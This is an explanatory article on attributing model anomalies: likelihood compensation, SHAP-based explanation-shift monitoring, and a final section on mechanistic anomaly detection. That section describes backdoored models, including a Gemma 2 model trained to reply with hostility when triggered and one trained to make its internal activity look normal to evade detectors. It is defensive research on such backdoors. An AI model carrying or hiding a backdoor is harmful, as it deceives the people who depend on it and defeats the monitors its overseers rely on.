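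The method only needs to query the model, so it works without the training data. It estimates $\sigma^2$ from the errors on other test observations, giving more weight to similar ones. It finds $\delta$ by starting near zero and repeatedly moving in the direction that reduces the objective, estimating slopes from random changes to the input.

Because this search is local, saturation can stop it. For $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$ with a measured value of 0.5, a correction of −1.5 to $x$ would match the measurement exactly, but the slope at 2 is zero. Unless some of the random changes bring $x$ below 1, the search can't detect that decreasing $x$ would help.

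### Which features get the correction

With several features, many different corrections can bring the prediction to $y$, and the penalties decide among them. For a linear model with $\nu = 0$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{y - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda \sigma^2}\; w,$$

where $w$ contains the weights per standard deviation. The measured value determines the sign and the size of the correction, but the ranking of the features is the ranking of the weights, whatever $y$ is. Raising $\nu$ drops the features with small weights without reordering the rest. For a linear model, then, likelihood compensation blames the same features for every anomaly.

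Idé and Abe found something similar in their experiments on non-linear models. For the five largest anomalies in each of three datasets, they compared likelihood compensation with methods applied to $f - y$. The table shows the average share of the top quarter of features that each method had in common with likelihood compensation, and how often LIME's signs did not contradict it.

| Dataset | Top features shared with LIME | Top features shared with z-scores | Signs consistent with LIME |
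|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| California house prices | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

LIME mostly picked the same features as likelihood compensation, although its attributions don't depend on the deviation. Likelihood compensation mainly adds the direction and size of the correction. In one Boston district, for example, homes were cheap for their number of rooms. LIME gave rooms a positive coefficient, because more rooms raise the predicted price, while likelihood compensation gave a negative one, because fewer rooms would fit the actual price. Nobody knew the true causes of these anomalies, so the comparison can't show which method was right.

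The z-scores differ from the other methods' scores because they don't account for the relationship between the features and the outcome. One California area had an unusually large average household size, so its z-score for that feature was high. All the other methods gave the feature a score near zero because household size is only weakly related to house values in these data.

Likelihood compensation can only correct features that the model uses. If damp corroded the bearing and caused the extra 50 micrometres of wear, humidity would still get a correction of zero, and the method would correct the bearing temperature upward instead. It would do the same if the wear gauge were broken. Idé and Abe accept that a measured value may be noisy, but regard the problem as ill-posed for any method if the error in $y$ is far outside the expected range.

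A single correction can also hide uncertainty. A follow-up paper, *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), computes a probability distribution for each feature's score.

### The office building

Idé and colleagues tried the method on an office building in India. A commercial tool, which they could query but not inspect, predicted the building's electricity use from 12 variables describing the weather and the time. They had one month of hourly measurements. The ten professionals they interviewed beforehand mostly wanted to know how uncertain the forecasts were and what explained past anomalies.

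The anomaly score was noticeably high on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. The researchers computed one correction per day to fit all 24 hourly measurements together. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and to the variables that mark Saturdays and Sundays, because the building's electricity use resembled that of a weekend.

The 19th was a national holiday, as was 2 October. The researchers concluded that the building's equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked a full calendar. LIME and z-scores showed little beyond the ordinary weekly pattern. The comparison didn't include Shapley values or integrated gradients because the researchers had neither training data nor an obvious baseline.

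The holiday independently supports the explanation, so this is better evidence than the professionals' approval alone, but it comes from only one building and one month. LIME was applied to $f - y$, so the case doesn't show how well it would have done on the squared error. The corrected input also doesn't describe a real day, because a small correction to the Saturday variable makes a Thursday partly a Saturday. Idé and colleagues note that the penalty can rule out impossible inputs, which would be worth doing here.

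### Watching for shifts in attributions

Measured outcomes often arrive months after the prediction, or never. A bank can't check a loan model against defaults that haven't happened yet, so monitoring software usually compares new inputs or new predictions with those from the training period. It can also compare the attributions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lundberg and others monitored SHAP values in 2020 to find bugs in data pipelines, and it turns the idea into a general detector.

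They define explanation shift as a statistical distance between the attributions for the training data and those for new data. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute the SHAP values of the model's predictions on held-out data from the training period.
2. Compute the SHAP values on the new data.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
4. If its AUROC on fresh examples is about 0.5, report no shift. Otherwise, use the classifier's weights to see which features' attributions have changed.

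In one simulation, two standard normal features were independent during training but had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. A boosted-tree model had learned to predict their product. With 50,000 samples, a standard test found no significant change in either feature's own distribution (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but the same test on the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

This follows from the formula for Shapley values. For the model $x_1 x_2$ with independent, mean-zero reference data, each feature's attribution is half of the product, $x_1 x_2 / 2$. This attribution averages 0 when the features are uncorrelated and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.2. Attributions can therefore reflect a change in how features combine, provided the model uses the combination.

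For an additive model, checking attributions one at a time misses the same change in correlation. The attribution of $x_1$ in $x_1 + x_2$ is $x_1$ minus its mean, so its distribution stays the same when the correlation changes. A linear classifier on the two attributions also misses it, even though the variance of the predictions rises from 2 to 2.4.

The table compares the kinds of monitoring on three simulated changes from Mougan and colleagues. In "Swapped ranges", the model is $x_1 + x_2$, the range of $x_1$ changes from 0–1 to 1–2, and the range of $x_2$ changes from 1–2 to 0–1.

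| Change in the data | Inputs, one at a time | Inputs together | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, when the model uses the product | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Shift in a feature the model ignores | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Swapped ranges | Detected | Detected | Missed | Detected |

A test on all the inputs together also detects the change in correlation. The advantage of attribution monitoring over input monitoring is that it ignores changes that don't affect the model and can identify the features involved.

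Attribution monitoring can detect changes that prediction monitoring misses because they cancel out in the total. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses completeness to prove that inputs with different predictions must have different attributions, although inputs with the same prediction can also have different attributions.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute took longer than 20 minutes, and applied it to 2018 data. The attributions shifted least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the shift. Census data have a separate code for citizens born in Puerto Rico and other US territories, which probably explains much of that shift.

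A shift in attributions doesn't show that the model has become less accurate or that the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed. Detecting a change in that relationship requires measured outcomes. If a wet season starts to corrode the pump's bearing, input monitoring will detect the rise in humidity. Attribution monitoring will show no change, even as the model's predictions get worse, because the model ignores humidity.

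### Outputs that trusted examples can't account for

Attributing a model's behaviour to examples instead of features leads to a different kind of detector. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a network produced in an unusual way, even if the outputs look normal. Researchers usually test it on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph.

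*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a set of trusted examples, which the model is known to process normally, can account for the model's output on a new input $x$. This gives one anomaly score for the whole input and doesn't show which pixels or words were responsible. The method adapts influence functions, a tool for training data attribution, but the trusted examples don't have to come from the training data.

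The procedure makes many slightly altered copies of the network by adding noise to its weights while keeping them close to the originals. It records each copy's loss, a measure of error, on every trusted example and on the new input. Since the new input has no label, the original network's own prediction serves as one. If $\ell$ is the loss, $w$ the altered weights, $T$ the trusted set and $\hat y$ the prediction, the basic score is

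$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{z \in T} \text{corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big).$$

Two inputs that rely on the same parts of the network should have losses that rise and fall together as the weights change. If the loss on an output has a low average correlation with the losses on trusted examples, those examples don't explain the output, so the detector flags it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should stand out in this way because, to avoid harming normal accuracy, it has to depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal inputs.

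They tested the method on 25 combinations of attacks and image datasets, with 5 percent of the training images poisoned. The defence rating combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, cutting an attack's success rate from 100 to 10 percent while losing 4 points of accuracy gives $(0.90 - 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93$.

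The best version that judges inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method, STRIP, which perturbs the input and measures how uncertain the predictions are. When the detector could compare all the test inputs with each other, its average rose to 0.97. For the detection methods, including STRIP, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating, so the figures are probably optimistic for a system that has to set its threshold in advance. With 0.1 percent of the images poisoned, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the rating for doing nothing.

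The language model tests compared the new method with detectors that look for unusual internal activity. In one test, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, and the best alternative had 0.76. In another test, the attacker had trained the model to make its internal activity look normal. The new method scored 1.00 and the best alternative 0.91. The triggered reply in these tests was always the same hostile sentence, so anyone reading the outputs would have noticed it. A backdoor with ordinary-looking replies would be a harder test.

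The method takes more computation than detectors that only read internal activity, because it computes gradients to generate many copies of the network and then runs them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less computationally demanding detector first and using their method to check what it flags. Users also need trusted examples that the model both answers correctly and processes normally, and normal processing is harder to verify. The researchers report that performance declines gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted set contains the trigger.
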